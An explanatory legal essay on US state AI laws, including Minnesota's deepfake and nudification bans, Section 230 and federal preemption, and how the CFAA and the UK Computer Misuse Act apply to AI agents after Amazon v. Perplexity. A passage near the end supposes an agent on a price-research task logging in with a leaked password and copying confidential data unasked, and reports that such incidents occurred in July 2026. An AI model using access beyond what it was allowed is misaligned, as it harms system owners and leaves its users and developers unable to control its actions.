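Franson gave two explanations for the delay. She said the legislature had amended the law in 2024, but the court answered that the amendments changed only its timing and penalties, not the basic prohibition. She also said 2023 had no federal elections. The court pointed out that Minnesota had held state and local elections that year and that Franson had not limited her claim to federal candidates.

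Her stronger argument was that even a brief loss of free speech is irreparable harm, a principle that had helped Kohls in California. The Eighth Circuit replied that the cases behind the principle did not involve delay, and that the Supreme Court also expects "reasonable diligence" from people who want an early injunction. In another 2026 case, *Maixner v. Eidsness*, the Eighth Circuit reversed an injunction because the trial judge had presumed irreparable harm from a likely First Amendment violation. A strong free-speech claim is therefore less help in getting an early injunction in Minnesota than in California.

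Colloton noted that the trial court may still give Franson a permanent injunction against the law if she wins on the merits, despite her delay. The plaintiffs had added to the wait by agreeing to pause the case during their appeal, because they hoped for guidance on the constitutional questions. Colloton replied that the court "does not sit to dispense guidance" on matters it need not decide.

### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

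In May 2026 Minnesota enacted a second deepfake law, this time on "nudification", the use of software to create a realistic intimate image of a real person from an ordinary photograph. It was the first state to try to outlaw the technology, according to Fortune (2026). The House passed the bill 132 to 1 and the Senate 65 to 0. The law penalizes the company that provides the website, app or other tool, not the user, according to *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). The penalty can reach $500,000 per violation, and victims may also sue.

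The statute applies if a tool alters or generates an image to show an intimate part that the original did not show. Intimate parts include the breast, buttocks, groin and inner thigh. The result must also be so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to an identifiable individual. The law is technology-specific by design because it exempts images that depend on substantial human skill, such as those made by hand in Photoshop.

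Legislators had more evidence than those who wrote the election laws. Three women testified that a man they had trusted for years had used nudification software on photographs of them and dozens of other women. Written testimony cited an estimate that an image-editing feature launched on one social media platform had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) identifies the tool as Grok, the chatbot and image generator made by Musk's company xAI.

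xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect. It accepted that the state may ban distributing fake nude images without consent, but claimed that this law restricts speech because of its content and covers far too much lawful speech. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) replies to its arguments one by one:

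| xAI's argument | Minnesota's answer |
|---|---|
| The law is content-based, so strict scrutiny applies | The law regulates a feature of a tool, which is conduct |
| It covers images without nudity, such as a person in swimwear | The injury is exposing a part of the body that the person chose to cover |
| It has no exemption for political, medical, artistic or journalistic images | People can make those images by other means, and obvious satire is not realistic enough to count |
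| It covers images made with the subject's consent | A consenting adult can take a real photograph |
| It punishes providers without fault, even if they ban nudification and enforce the ban | xAI can already identify and count illegal uses of its tool |
| It covers images that nobody distributes | The harm occurs when the tool makes the image and shows it to the user |
| Existing laws against distribution restrict less speech | Those laws apply after the harm, and more than half of victims don't know who did it |

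Minnesota also argued that xAI had no free-speech interest to defend. In the state's view, Grok's users are the speakers, and xAI can't represent users who want nudified images because its own rules forbid such images. X Corp. had a similar problem in the election case. Both companies say they don't want the conduct these laws punish, which gives a state a reason to question their standing.

The state's lawyers argue that the law's focus on AI tools is evidence of "narrow tailoring", because it leaves other ways of creating the same image alone. They compare existing distribution laws to setting out buckets in a flooding room instead of fixing the leak. This is a reasonable defense if automation is the source of the harm, since few people can make a convincing fake by hand but anyone can type a request to Grok. But it conflicts with the state's claim that the image injures victims' dignity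 as soon as it exists, because a convincing image made in Photoshop would cause the same injury and the law would permit it.

Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Judge* (2026), argues that Minnesota already had a better model. In 2020 the state's supreme court upheld a law against sharing private sexual images without consent, even under strict scrutiny. That law applied whatever technology the offender used, but it required intent and lack of consent, covered only private speech, and exempted speech such as journalism. The nudification law has almost none of those limits. Masnick quotes the legal commentator Kathryn Tewson, who pointed out that Grok would violate the nudification law if, at her own request, it turned a picture of her in a sundress into one of her in a bikini.

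The trial judge issued two orders without deciding whether these criticisms were right. On July 31, Judge Donovan Frank (2026), in *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, refused an emergency order because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, filing its motion three days before it took effect. He cited Provinzino's ruling against Franson. On September 4, after written arguments and a hearing, he refused a preliminary injunction, again mainly because of the delay. He also found that the balance of harms and the public interest favored the state "steeply". MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* reports that he called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, Pamela Chestek's record of the case, confirms that he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win.

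Masnick objects that a three-month delay in suing does not make a loss of free-speech rights reparable. This objection is more persuasive for xAI than for Franson, who had lived under the election law for over a year. The nudification law did not apply until August 1, so any injury to xAI would begin that day however early it sued. Filing in May would mainly have given the judge more time. Lack of time was a good reason to refuse an order on July 31, but a weaker one in September, when he had full arguments from both sides.

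The state's best reply was to compare the case with challenges to Minnesota's ban on prediction markets, which had the same starting date. Challengers to that ban filed three suits between May 19 and June 3, and the court had time to hear full arguments and rule on July 27. If a well-funded company could have sued that early and didn't, a judge has some reason to doubt that it expected serious harm. Yet the law did affect speech while the case continued. xAI had told the court that it would suspend features for Minnesota users, and Ticong (2026) reports in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* that Grok had changed in the state before the September ruling.

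On October 2, the Eighth Circuit granted xAI an injunction pending appeal. xAI had disputed the finding of delay, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). But the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports. The judges may have thought the law was probably unconstitutional, or only that Frank was too strict about timing.

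The same appeals court had recently shown that it will overrule a trial judge on free speech when the merits are before it. In August, Judge Stras (2026) wrote an opinion disagreeing with a trial judge's refusal to grant a preliminary injunction to Minnesotans who wanted to express their belief that certain felons cannot vote. That judge had ruled on whether the state could criminalize the speech. Because Frank had not ruled on free speech, the appeals court had no finding on it to approve or reject.

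### Whom a ruling protects

xAI's original motion asked Frank to bar enforcement "against xAI", so Minnesota may still be free to enforce the nudification law against other companies. Limits of this kind have become more important since June 2025, when the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. CASA*. That case concerned President Trump's order restricting birthright citizenship, which several trial judges had blocked for the whole country. The Court held that such universal injunctions probably exceed the powers that Congress gave federal courts in 1789. A judge may give the plaintiffs complete relief, and other people benefit only if protecting the plaintiffs requires it.

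The decision was about a presidential order, but it also affects challenges to state laws because its reasoning concerns the powers of federal courts. People who did not sue can still benefit from an appeals court's ruling, because trial judges in its region have to follow it. Challengers can also sue as a class or through a trade association such as NetChoice, and a ruling for the association may protect all its members.

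A state can also give up enforcement that a court order still permits. A week after Judge Mendez's judgment for X Corp. and Rumble, California agreed to stop enforcing AB 2655 against all online platforms, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement*, 2025). The agreement ends if an appeals court vacates the judgment. Until then, AB 2655 has no practical effect on the platforms it was meant to regulate, because the state agreed to extend the judge's order to all of them. Montana, by contrast, can still enforce its election-deepfake law against everyone except Dan Bartel and his committee.

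### How Section 230 displaced AB 2655

AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230 as follows:

1. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove certain deceptive election content within 72 hours of a report, a deadline given in the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. It also included duties to label content and handle reports, and ways to enforce those duties.
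2. Section 230 forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of content that somebody else provided.
3. Deciding whether to keep, remove or label a user's post is a publisher's job. A state that penalizes X for leaving Kohls's video online therefore treats X as the publisher of Kohls's video.
4. Section 230 also bars liability under any state law that is inconsistent with it. Because the Constitution makes federal law supreme, the state's duties give way.

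Mendez told the parties that platforms "don't have anything to do with these videos". He also relied on a part of Section 230 that protects services for giving people the technical means to block objectionable material.

California had argued that the deepfakes were lies that cause "specific tangible harms" and have no First Amendment protection, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*. Even if that was true, it did not answer the Section 230 claim. Defamation has no First Amendment protection either, but a person defamed in a post on X can usually sue only the post's author. In an appeal brief, the law firm Cahill contends that the legislature had acknowledged significant Section 230 problems in its records before the bill became law.

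AB 2655 would have conflicted with Section 230 even if its wording had been technology-neutral, because it put the duty on companies that host other people's posts. A law making platforms remove every false photograph of a candidate, however it was made, would have had the same problem. AB 2839 avoided this conflict for ordinary users by making the people who post deepfakes liable, but it failed on free-speech grounds. X won in California under Section 230 but lost in Minnesota because it could not show that the state's election law covered its conduct, so there was no decision on whether that law conflicts with Section 230.

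Whether Section 230 protects nudification tools is a newer question. The law covers only content provided by someone else, but Grok generates the image itself when a user asks for it. A court could decide that xAI helped create the image and so can't use this defense. xAI has not tested this question in Minnesota, where its complaint relies on the First Amendment.

### Federal efforts to displace state AI laws

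Section 230, a federal statute passed in 1996, displaced AB 2655. Opponents of state AI laws want Congress to pass a new statute that would displace many of them at once. In May 2025 the House approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it.

President Trump then acted without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he told the Attorney General to create an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days, solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. The task force may argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful.

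Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) explains why Trump's executive order did not block state AI laws, despite news reports that it had. An executive order instructs federal employees and can't invalidate a state law. The order itself acknowledges that the administration "must act with the Congress" to create a national standard. If the task force sues, it must persuade a judge that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law. Private companies can already make the same arguments.

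Federal lawyers have an advantage over private challengers because the government can sue a state in its own name to defend the supremacy of federal law. It would not have to show, as Kohls and X did, that it was likely to violate the state law. The federal government recently sued a state over its regulation of a new kind of business in *United States v. Minnesota*, part of the litigation over Minnesota's prediction-market ban. In an AI case, it would still need a federal rule that conflicts with the state's. Finding one will be difficult for most AI laws unless Congress passes a broad AI statute or a federal agency uses its existing powers to make binding rules.

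A new federal statute could displace a state law, however well drafted. Which state laws it displaced would depend on how Congress described them. A ban on state laws "about artificial intelligence" would remove technology-specific statutes but leave general rules on fraud and defamation in place, even where those rules apply to the same deepfake. A legislature that expects such a ban therefore has a reason, unrelated to the pace of technical change, to write in technology-neutral terms.

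### State laws that burden interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts have long inferred that states may not interfere with that commerce too much, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Lawyers call this inference the dormant Commerce Clause. It matters for AI because a developer usually offers the same model throughout the country, so one state's rules may affect customers in other states.

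Courts apply the principle through two main tests. They nearly always reject a law that favors local businesses over out-of-state competitors. If a law treats both alike, challengers must show that its burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighs its local benefits, which is much harder. A state AI law that applies equally to local and out-of-state developers would normally face the second test.

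Challengers sometimes make a broader claim, that a state may not regulate business outside its borders at all. xAI made this claim against Colorado's AI Act in April 2026, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026). A federal judge accepted a similar argument in 1997 when she blocked a New York law on internet material harmful to minors, reasoning that people who publish online can't keep their work out of New York. But the Supreme Court weakened the claim in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although nearly all the farms were in other states. The Court allowed the ban and rejected the idea that a large effect on out-of-state business is enough to invalidate a state law.

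Companies can now often adapt their services to one state. xAI changed Grok for Minnesota users, which weakens any claim that the state's nudification law forces it to change the product everywhere. Such a claim is stronger against duties that apply before a model's release, such as a required test during training, because a developer can't easily train one model for Minnesota and another for Iowa. But *Ross* suggests that this difficulty would not invalidate a law without proof that the law's burden clearly exceeded its benefits.

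Masnick, writing about the executive order in 2025, warns that the Justice Department could regret winning such a case. A broad ruling against one state's AI law might also invalidate state laws on age verification and social media, including many that Republican legislatures passed. Courts have been reluctant to go that far, partly, he thinks, because the First Amendment has given them a simpler way to reject many internet laws.

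### Outcomes of the challenges so far

The table lists seven AI-specific state laws that have produced court rulings. Only some of those rulings decided whether the law was constitutional.

| Law | Ground of the main ruling | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839, election deepfakes | Free speech and vagueness | Permanently blocked for the named plaintiffs |
| California AB 2655, duties of platforms | Preempted by Section 230 | Permanently blocked for X Corp. and Rumble; the state has agreed not to enforce it against other platforms while the judgment stands |
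| Hawaii Act 191, election deepfakes | Free speech | Permanently blocked in January 2026 |
| Montana Senate Bill 25, election deepfakes | Probable free-speech violation | Blocked since September 2026 for one challenger and his committee |
| Minnesota election-deepfake law | Standing and delay | In force |
| Minnesota nudification ban | Delay in the trial court; no reasons given on appeal | Blocked since October 2026 during xAI's appeal |
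| California training-data disclosure law | xAI did not show that it would probably win | Injunction refused in March 2026; xAI appealed |

The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *The Persuasion Lab* (2026) reproduces part of an article whose headline claims that almost every first-generation state AI law has failed. The table gives this claim some support if "failed" means that a court has blocked a law for at least one party, which is true of five of the seven laws. But courts have reached final judgments against only three. One of those, AB 2655, failed because of a federal statute, so it isn't evidence that states can't regulate deepfakes without violating free speech. The article also describes AB 2655 as struck down in its entirety, but although the judgment covers the whole law, it bars enforcement against only two companies.

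The only disclosure law in the table has done better than the speech restrictions. The judge refused to block it and criticized xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The judge ruled on the probable strength of xAI's case, so the decision is better evidence about validity than either of Frank's orders, although it was also preliminary.

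The claim looks much weaker against all the laws that states have passed. By April 2025 at least 22 states had election-deepfake laws, according to Public Citizen figures that PYMNTS cites. The rulings in the table concern the election laws of four states, and courts have blocked such laws in three of them. Most states' election-deepfake laws are missing from the table, even though laws of this kind are unusually vulnerable to free-speech challenges.

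The laws that reached court are not a random sample, because people who bring test cases look for a law with obvious defects, a sympathetic plaintiff and a favorable court. A few challengers account for most of the table. Musk's companies challenged four of the seven laws, Kohls challenged three, and The Babylon Bee was involved in three. They mostly chose laws that restrict or require speech, which may have to survive strict scrutiny. A law on how an insurer uses AI to assess claims would usually face only rational basis review, so a company has less reason to spend money challenging it.

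Looking only at challenged laws makes state AI laws seem more fragile than they probably are. But an unchallenged law is not necessarily valid. Officials may never enforce it, so nobody faces enough of a threat to establish standing. People may also obey an unconstitutional law because suing would be a greater burden than staying silent. If Dawn O'Brien had kept her AI images to herself and The Babylon Bee had not sued, Hawaii's Act 191 would have remained in force with no court ruling against it.

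## How computer-crime statutes of the 1980s have aged

State AI laws are too new to show how decades of technical change affect a technology-specific statute, but computer-crime laws date back to 1978, when Florida passed the first. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, in 1986. The CFAA is still in force, and in August 2026 a federal appeals court applied it to an AI agent that shops on Amazon. But lawyers and judges have disagreed for most of its forty years about what it prohibits.

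### Why theft and trespass law fitted badly

Before 1978, a prosecutor who wanted to charge someone with breaking into a computer had to use property law. Trespass and burglary were the obvious comparisons, but they usually required part of the defendant's body to enter the property, which did not happen when someone dialed in from home. Kerr (2003), in *Cybercrime's Scope*, found no sign that anyone had ever prosecuted computer misuse as either crime.

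Prosecutors used theft law, which requires that the victim lose something. In *United States v. Seidlitz*, a former employee of a military contractor used a stolen password to copy the company's most valuable software, but the company still had its own copy. According to Kalat's column on the history of cybersecurity, *Nervous System*, the district court concluded that nothing had crossed state lines because the original data never left the victim's computer. The Fourth Circuit still held the former employee guilty of wire fraud.

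Kerr argues that judges in such cases first decided whether the defendant had done real harm and, if so, called it theft. Courts found that a drug-enforcement agent had converted government property by downloading the names of undercover agents, which he planned to sell to drug dealers, but that a defense-intelligence employee had not done so by filling a classified computer with documents about ballroom dancing. Both results seem reasonable, but people could not tell in advance what the old law prohibited, and it did not cover an intruder who looked around and left.

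Supporters of new legislation wanted to punish the intrusion itself. Donald Ingraham, a state prosecutor, pointed out that legislatures have burglary laws as well as theft laws. Without burglary laws, a shopkeeper would have to calculate the value of the floor space a burglar had occupied and charge him with stealing it.

Florida's act made it a felony to access a computer willfully, knowingly and without authorization, even if no harm followed. The version in the Florida Senate's *Computer-Related Crimes* (1998) describes a computer as "an internally programmed, automatic device that performs data processing", which covers both a 1978 mainframe and a modern phone. The legislature acknowledged that other criminal laws might already cover some computer crime and called the act "supplemental".

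Nine states soon copied the Florida law, and its author, Bill Nelson, promoted a federal version. He complained that a thief who took a $5 million program might be prosecuted only for stealing the $5 cassette tape that held it. His proposals failed repeatedly. Kalat reports that companies with large computer systems were reluctant to admit to a problem, and that a witness told Congress that nobody had yet been prosecuted under Florida's law. Opinion changed after 1983, when the film *WarGames* showed a teenager nearly starting a nuclear war from his home computer and a real intrusion by young hackers seemed to confirm the danger. A 1984 House report said the film showed realistically what a personal computer could do. The digital-rights group EFF notes in its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (2026) that the report was wrong about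 this.

### From bank computers to every computer

The 1984 law protected only classified information, certain financial records and government computers. Congress then widened it several times:

| Year | Main change to coverage |
|---|---|
| 1986 | The CFAA added crimes of computer fraud, damage and trafficking in passwords. Several offenses applied to a "federal interest computer", which meant one used by the government or a bank, or one of several computers in different states used in the same crime. |
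| 1990 | Congress lengthened the list of financial institutions. |
| 1994 | Victims gained the right to sue, and the damage offense came to cover computers used in interstate commerce. |
| 1996 | "Protected computer" replaced "federal interest computer" and included any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce or communication. The ban on obtaining information no longer applied only to financial and government data. |
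| 2001 | The law reached computers abroad that affect American commerce or communication. |
| 2008 | A computer only had to affect interstate commerce, and prosecutors no longer had to prove an interstate communication when someone obtained information. |
| 2020 | Congress added computers in voting systems. |

The most important change to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act came in 1996, when Congress replaced the term "federal interest computer" with "protected computer." Legislators had drafted the old term when a few institutions owned the computers worth protecting, and the internet made it obsolete within ten years. The new term has lasted because it depends on a computer's connection to commerce, not on who owns the computer or how it works. The law professor Sacharoff points out that any computer connected to the internet now qualifies.

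The CFAA's most technical definition, that of a computer, has caused surprisingly little trouble. It covers an electronic, magnetic, optical, electrochemical "or other high speed data processing device" and excludes an "automated typewriter or typesetter" and a portable calculator. The exclusions now look dated, but the Eighth Circuit readily applied the definition to a basic mobile phone in *United States v. Kramer* (2011). Because the list of techniques ends with a general phrase, the definition also covers new kinds of processors.

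The amendments made the rest of the statute harder to apply, because Congress extended it to nearly every computer without explaining what counted as unauthorized access. In 1984 it was usually clear who was allowed to use a government computer, since the agency gave accounts only to certain people. After 1996 the same prohibition applied to websites open to anyone, under terms that few visitors read.

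### What counts as access, and who authorizes it

The CFAA has never defined "access" or "authorization". Florida's statute did define access, starting with the verb "approach". Kansas adopted the same wording, but in *State v. Allen* (1996) its supreme court refused to apply it literally, because a person could then commit a crime by standing near a computer. The court held that a man who had dialed into a telephone company's computers had not gained access, since there was no proof that he had got past the password prompt. Three years earlier, in *State v. Riley*, Washington's supreme court had applied a similar definition and decided that a man who repeatedly dialed a company's computer to guess customers' codes did have access.

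The first major federal appeal concerned a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, which chose its own targets. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released it in 1988. He said he had not meant to cause damage, but a design mistake made the worm spread so fast that it disabled thousands of machines. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit upheld his conviction, holding that the government had to prove he intended the unauthorized access but not the damage. It also held that a person who may use some computers on a network still acts without authorization if he exploits their programs in ways unrelated to their intended function in order to enter others. The judges saw no need to define authorization for the jury because they considered the word to be "of common usage, without any technical or ambiguous meaning" (quoted in Kerr's *Norms of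 Computer Trespass*, 2016).

In 1994, Congress allowed private lawsuits under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Companies then sued competitors that used software to copy their public websites, and some judges decided that breaking a contract or ignoring an owner's wishes made access unauthorized. Because the same words define the crime, Kerr warned in 2003 that these rulings could turn millions of internet users into criminals. He proposed that courts limit the statute to people who get around a technical barrier, such as a password, and leave breaches of terms of service to contract law.

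Prosecutors charged Lori Drew, a Missouri woman, after she helped create a fake MySpace profile that was used to torment a teenage girl, who killed herself. In 2009 a federal judge in California set aside her conviction. He held that the statute would be unconstitutionally vague if breaching MySpace's terms were enough for a crime. The old law's poor fit with new conduct threatened its validity, and the judge avoided the problem by rejecting the broad interpretation.

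In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA, but that a user's consent is not enough once the computer's owner has expressly withdrawn permission. Power ran a website that let people see their accounts on several social networks in one place. With its users' permission, it logged in to Facebook and sent promotional messages to their friends. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its internet address, but Power changed addresses and continued.

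The Supreme Court did not interpret the CFAA's basic prohibition until *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), thirty-five years after the act became law. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a license plate in a police database. He had a valid password but broke a rule against personal use. The Court ruled for him, 6 to 3. It held that a person exceeds authorized access by entering files, folders or databases that are off limits to him, not by using permitted information for an improper purpose. The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down" test. The 1984 law had referred to the purpose of the access, but Congress removed those words in 1986, which supported Van Buren's reading. The Court did not decide whether limits on access must be technical or can also be set by contract.

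LinkedIn had meanwhile told hiQ Labs, a small analytics company, to stop copying public profiles. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit applied *Van Buren* and concluded that a website open to everyone probably has no gate to close, so its owner can't make a visit unauthorized under the anti-hacking statute by sending a letter. That ruling concerned only a preliminary injunction, and hiQ later lost under contract law. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, notes that the district court found hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

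By 2022, people in the Ninth Circuit had fairly clear guidance on accessing public pages and accounts whose owner had sent a warning letter, but almost none of it came from the statute's text. The guidance also assumed that the parties knew who was visiting the website.

### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

Perplexity, an AI company, launched a web browser called Comet in July 2025. It includes an optional AI agent, the Assistant, which can search Amazon for a product and buy it through the customer's own account. EFF's brief explains how the parts fit together, and the Ninth Circuit relied on that explanation:

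1. The browser, which runs on the customer's computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant, which runs inside the browser, takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers with the customer's instructions.
3. Perplexity's AI works out the next step and sends an instruction back.
4. The Assistant carries it out in the browser, and the browser sends any new request to Amazon.

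Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, and the customer's password stays on the customer's computer.

Amazon objected to agents that do not identify themselves. Browsers identify themselves to websites with a short text called a user-agent string. Amazon alleged that Comet sent Google Chrome's string, so Amazon could not tell the Assistant from a human shopper. Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive twice in September 2025, tried to block the Assistant, sent a formal demand on October 31 and sued on November 4.

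On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. She found that Perplexity's Comet browser entered password-protected accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", according to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026). Applying *Power Ventures*, she concluded that the customer's consent was not enough because Amazon had expressly refused permission. She also found that Amazon had met the statute's $5,000 loss requirement, because its employees had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet. Her order barred Perplexity's agents from customer accounts and required the company to destroy the data they had collected. She refused Perplexity's request that Amazon post a $1 billion bond. According to *Who's Really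 at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026), Perplexity appealed the next day, and stays kept the injunction from ever taking effect.

At the appeals hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung said that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy," according to Stockopedia. Perplexity likened the Assistant to a browser that fills in a shopper's address at checkout. Amazon replied that Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers.

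On August 4, 2026, a unanimous panel vacated the injunction. Judge Milan Smith's opinion addressed who had accessed Amazon's computers and did not discuss whether Amazon could withhold permission. Smith used *Van Buren*'s definition of access as entering a computer system or part of one. Under that definition, Perplexity's servers had not accessed Amazon's because they never communicated with them. Nor could the Assistant be the one that did, because the CFAA punishes "whoever intentionally accesses" a computer, and "whoever" means a person. "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool," Smith wrote, as quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). He concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help.

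Smith supported this reading with the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in favor of the defendant. The rule applied even though Amazon was suing for an injunction, because the same words define both the civil violation and the crime. If Perplexity had broken the law, customers might also have committed a crime by helping it gain access, and the panel doubted that Congress wanted that. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) also reports that the judges found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and thought an injunction would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology.

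Amazon's claim under California's computer-crime law failed for the same reason, although that law also covers a person who causes someone else's computer "to be accessed". This part of the opinion is less convincing, because Perplexity's servers determine each step the Assistant takes and can reasonably be said to cause the browser to open the next page.

Calling the Assistant a tool also does not settle whether Perplexity or the user accessed Amazon's computers. The definition of "whoever" that Smith cited, from the federal firearms chapter, includes companies, so Perplexity can be a defendant. People often enter computers with tools, as Morris did with his worm. The court still had to decide whose tool the Assistant was, and it chose the user because the user gave the orders and owned the computer that contacted Amazon. In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman compares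 the case with a 2007 dispute in which Ticketmaster defeated a company that supplied ticket-buying software to brokers and helped them run it. He expects courts to look closely at how much help a developer gives and to reach inconsistent results.

Smith wrote that the decision did not "establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and he left several questions open:

- *Developer control.* A company that controls its agent more closely, or whose own servers contact the website, might itself be the one with access.
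- *Authorization.* The panel did not decide whether Amazon's refusal made the Assistant's visits unauthorized or whether Amazon's losses were large enough. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) explains that the ruling on access made those questions unnecessary.
- *Other claims.* Amazon may still enforce its terms of service against its customers, and it may have tort claims against Perplexity.

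The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Perplexity's browser under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) gives developers a reason to consider how their agents connect to websites. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises them to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their agents visit. If Perplexity moved the browser to its own data center, a customer could place the same order and receive the same parcel, but the company might be liable. The result depended on network architecture, even though "access" is a technology-neutral word.

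On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling weakened website owners' control over powerful agents. The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case went back to the district court, where Amazon can still present more evidence.

### When nobody told the agent to enter

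Perplexity's customers told the Assistant to go to Amazon, so the case before the panel involved a person who intended the visit. Suppose instead that a woman asks an agent to find out what her competitors charge. The agent reaches a login page, tries a password it found in a leaked file, and copies a confidential price list. She did not ask for this and does not know about it, and the developer's rules may forbid it.

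The CFAA punishes a person who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization. The woman intended to get prices, not to enter that system, and the developer intended to sell a useful agent. The agent selected and used the password, but under *Amazon v. Perplexity* an agent is a tool, at least in the Ninth Circuit, and can't commit the offense. It is quite possible that a break-in has occurred and nobody has broken the main anti-hacking law. At the June hearing, Judge John Hinderaker said that the 1986 law was "not really built" for AI and asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" EFF observed after the ruling that the panel did not have to answer his question because a user had directed the Assistant.

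In *Morris*, the defendant didn't choose the computers that his worm entered, but the court readily found that he intended unauthorized access because he had built the worm to get into machines where he had no account. The same reasoning would cover someone who tells an AI agent to break into whatever computers it can, but not someone who gives an agent a lawful task and enough freedom to do it unlawfully.

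Prosecutors could also argue that a user who saw the agent testing passwords and looked away is guilty, because courts sometimes treat a person who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if she knew it. They would also have a stronger case against a developer that kept selling an agent after many such break-ins. But knowing that a product sometimes breaks into computers is closer to recklessness than to intent. In 1986, Congress raised the standard for some of these offenses from "knowingly" to "intentionally" to protect people who stumble into somebody else's files. The CFAA punishes reckless damage only when it follows intentional unauthorized access.

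AI laboratories had incidents of this general kind with their own models in July 2026, so the gap is no longer hypothetical. The computer's owner may have a tort claim, which can be based on carelessness. Criminal liability under the CFAA is much harder to establish, and a court would have to overcome the rule of lenity to create it.

### The UK's Computer Misuse Act

Britain also legislated after a prosecution under older law failed. In the mid-1980s, Robert Schifreen and Steve Gold got into Prestel, an early online information service, and opened Prince Philip's mailbox. Prosecutors charged them under a forgery statute, arguing that a password held briefly in the computer's memory was a forged instrument. The House of Lords, then the highest court, rejected that argument in 1988, and Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act in 1990.

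The act does not define "computer", because its drafters thought that any definition would soon be out of date. This has worked well. In a 1997 House of Lords case about a breath-testing machine, Lord Hoffmann described a computer as a device for storing, processing and retrieving information. But the American definition of a computer has lasted too, so the British record is not strong evidence for leaving the term undefined. Together, the two records suggest that whether a statute defines "computer" matters less than how it words the conduct it prohibits.

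Parliament defined access and authorization more carefully than Congress did. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 says what it means to secure access to a program or data, and it treats access as unauthorized if the person is not entitled to control that kind of access and lacks the consent of someone who is. Judges still disagreed. In 1997 the High Court cleared two police officers who had obtained details of cars from a police computer for private reasons, much as the American police officer Nathan Van Buren later did. Two years later the House of Lords disapproved of the High Court's reasoning in a case about an American Express employee who had looked at accounts outside her work. The House of Lords addressed the dispute nine years after the British act passed, whereas the US Supreme Court took thirty-five years under the American statute.

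The 1990 act's more specific offense, unauthorized "modification" of a computer's contents, aged worse. It suited viruses but not denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic until it stops working. A teenager sent a former employer about five million emails, and in 2005 a judge found that he had no case to answer because a mail server exists to receive email. The High Court reversed that ruling in 2006. Parliament replaced the offense the same year with one that covers any unauthorized act by someone who intends to impair a computer or is reckless about doing so. In 2015 it added an offense for attacks that cause serious damage, for example to human welfare or national security.

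The act's main remaining problem is that it has no defense for security researchers, who sometimes enter a system without permission to find and report its flaws. The government began a review in 2021, and in December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said it was looking at creating one. In the United States, the Justice Department addressed the same problem in 2022 by telling prosecutors not to charge good-faith research. A moderator noted in the Federalist Society's *Recent DOJ Policy for Charging Cases* that commentators disagreed about how much this changed. The department can withdraw the policy at any time, and the policy doesn't stop companies from suing.

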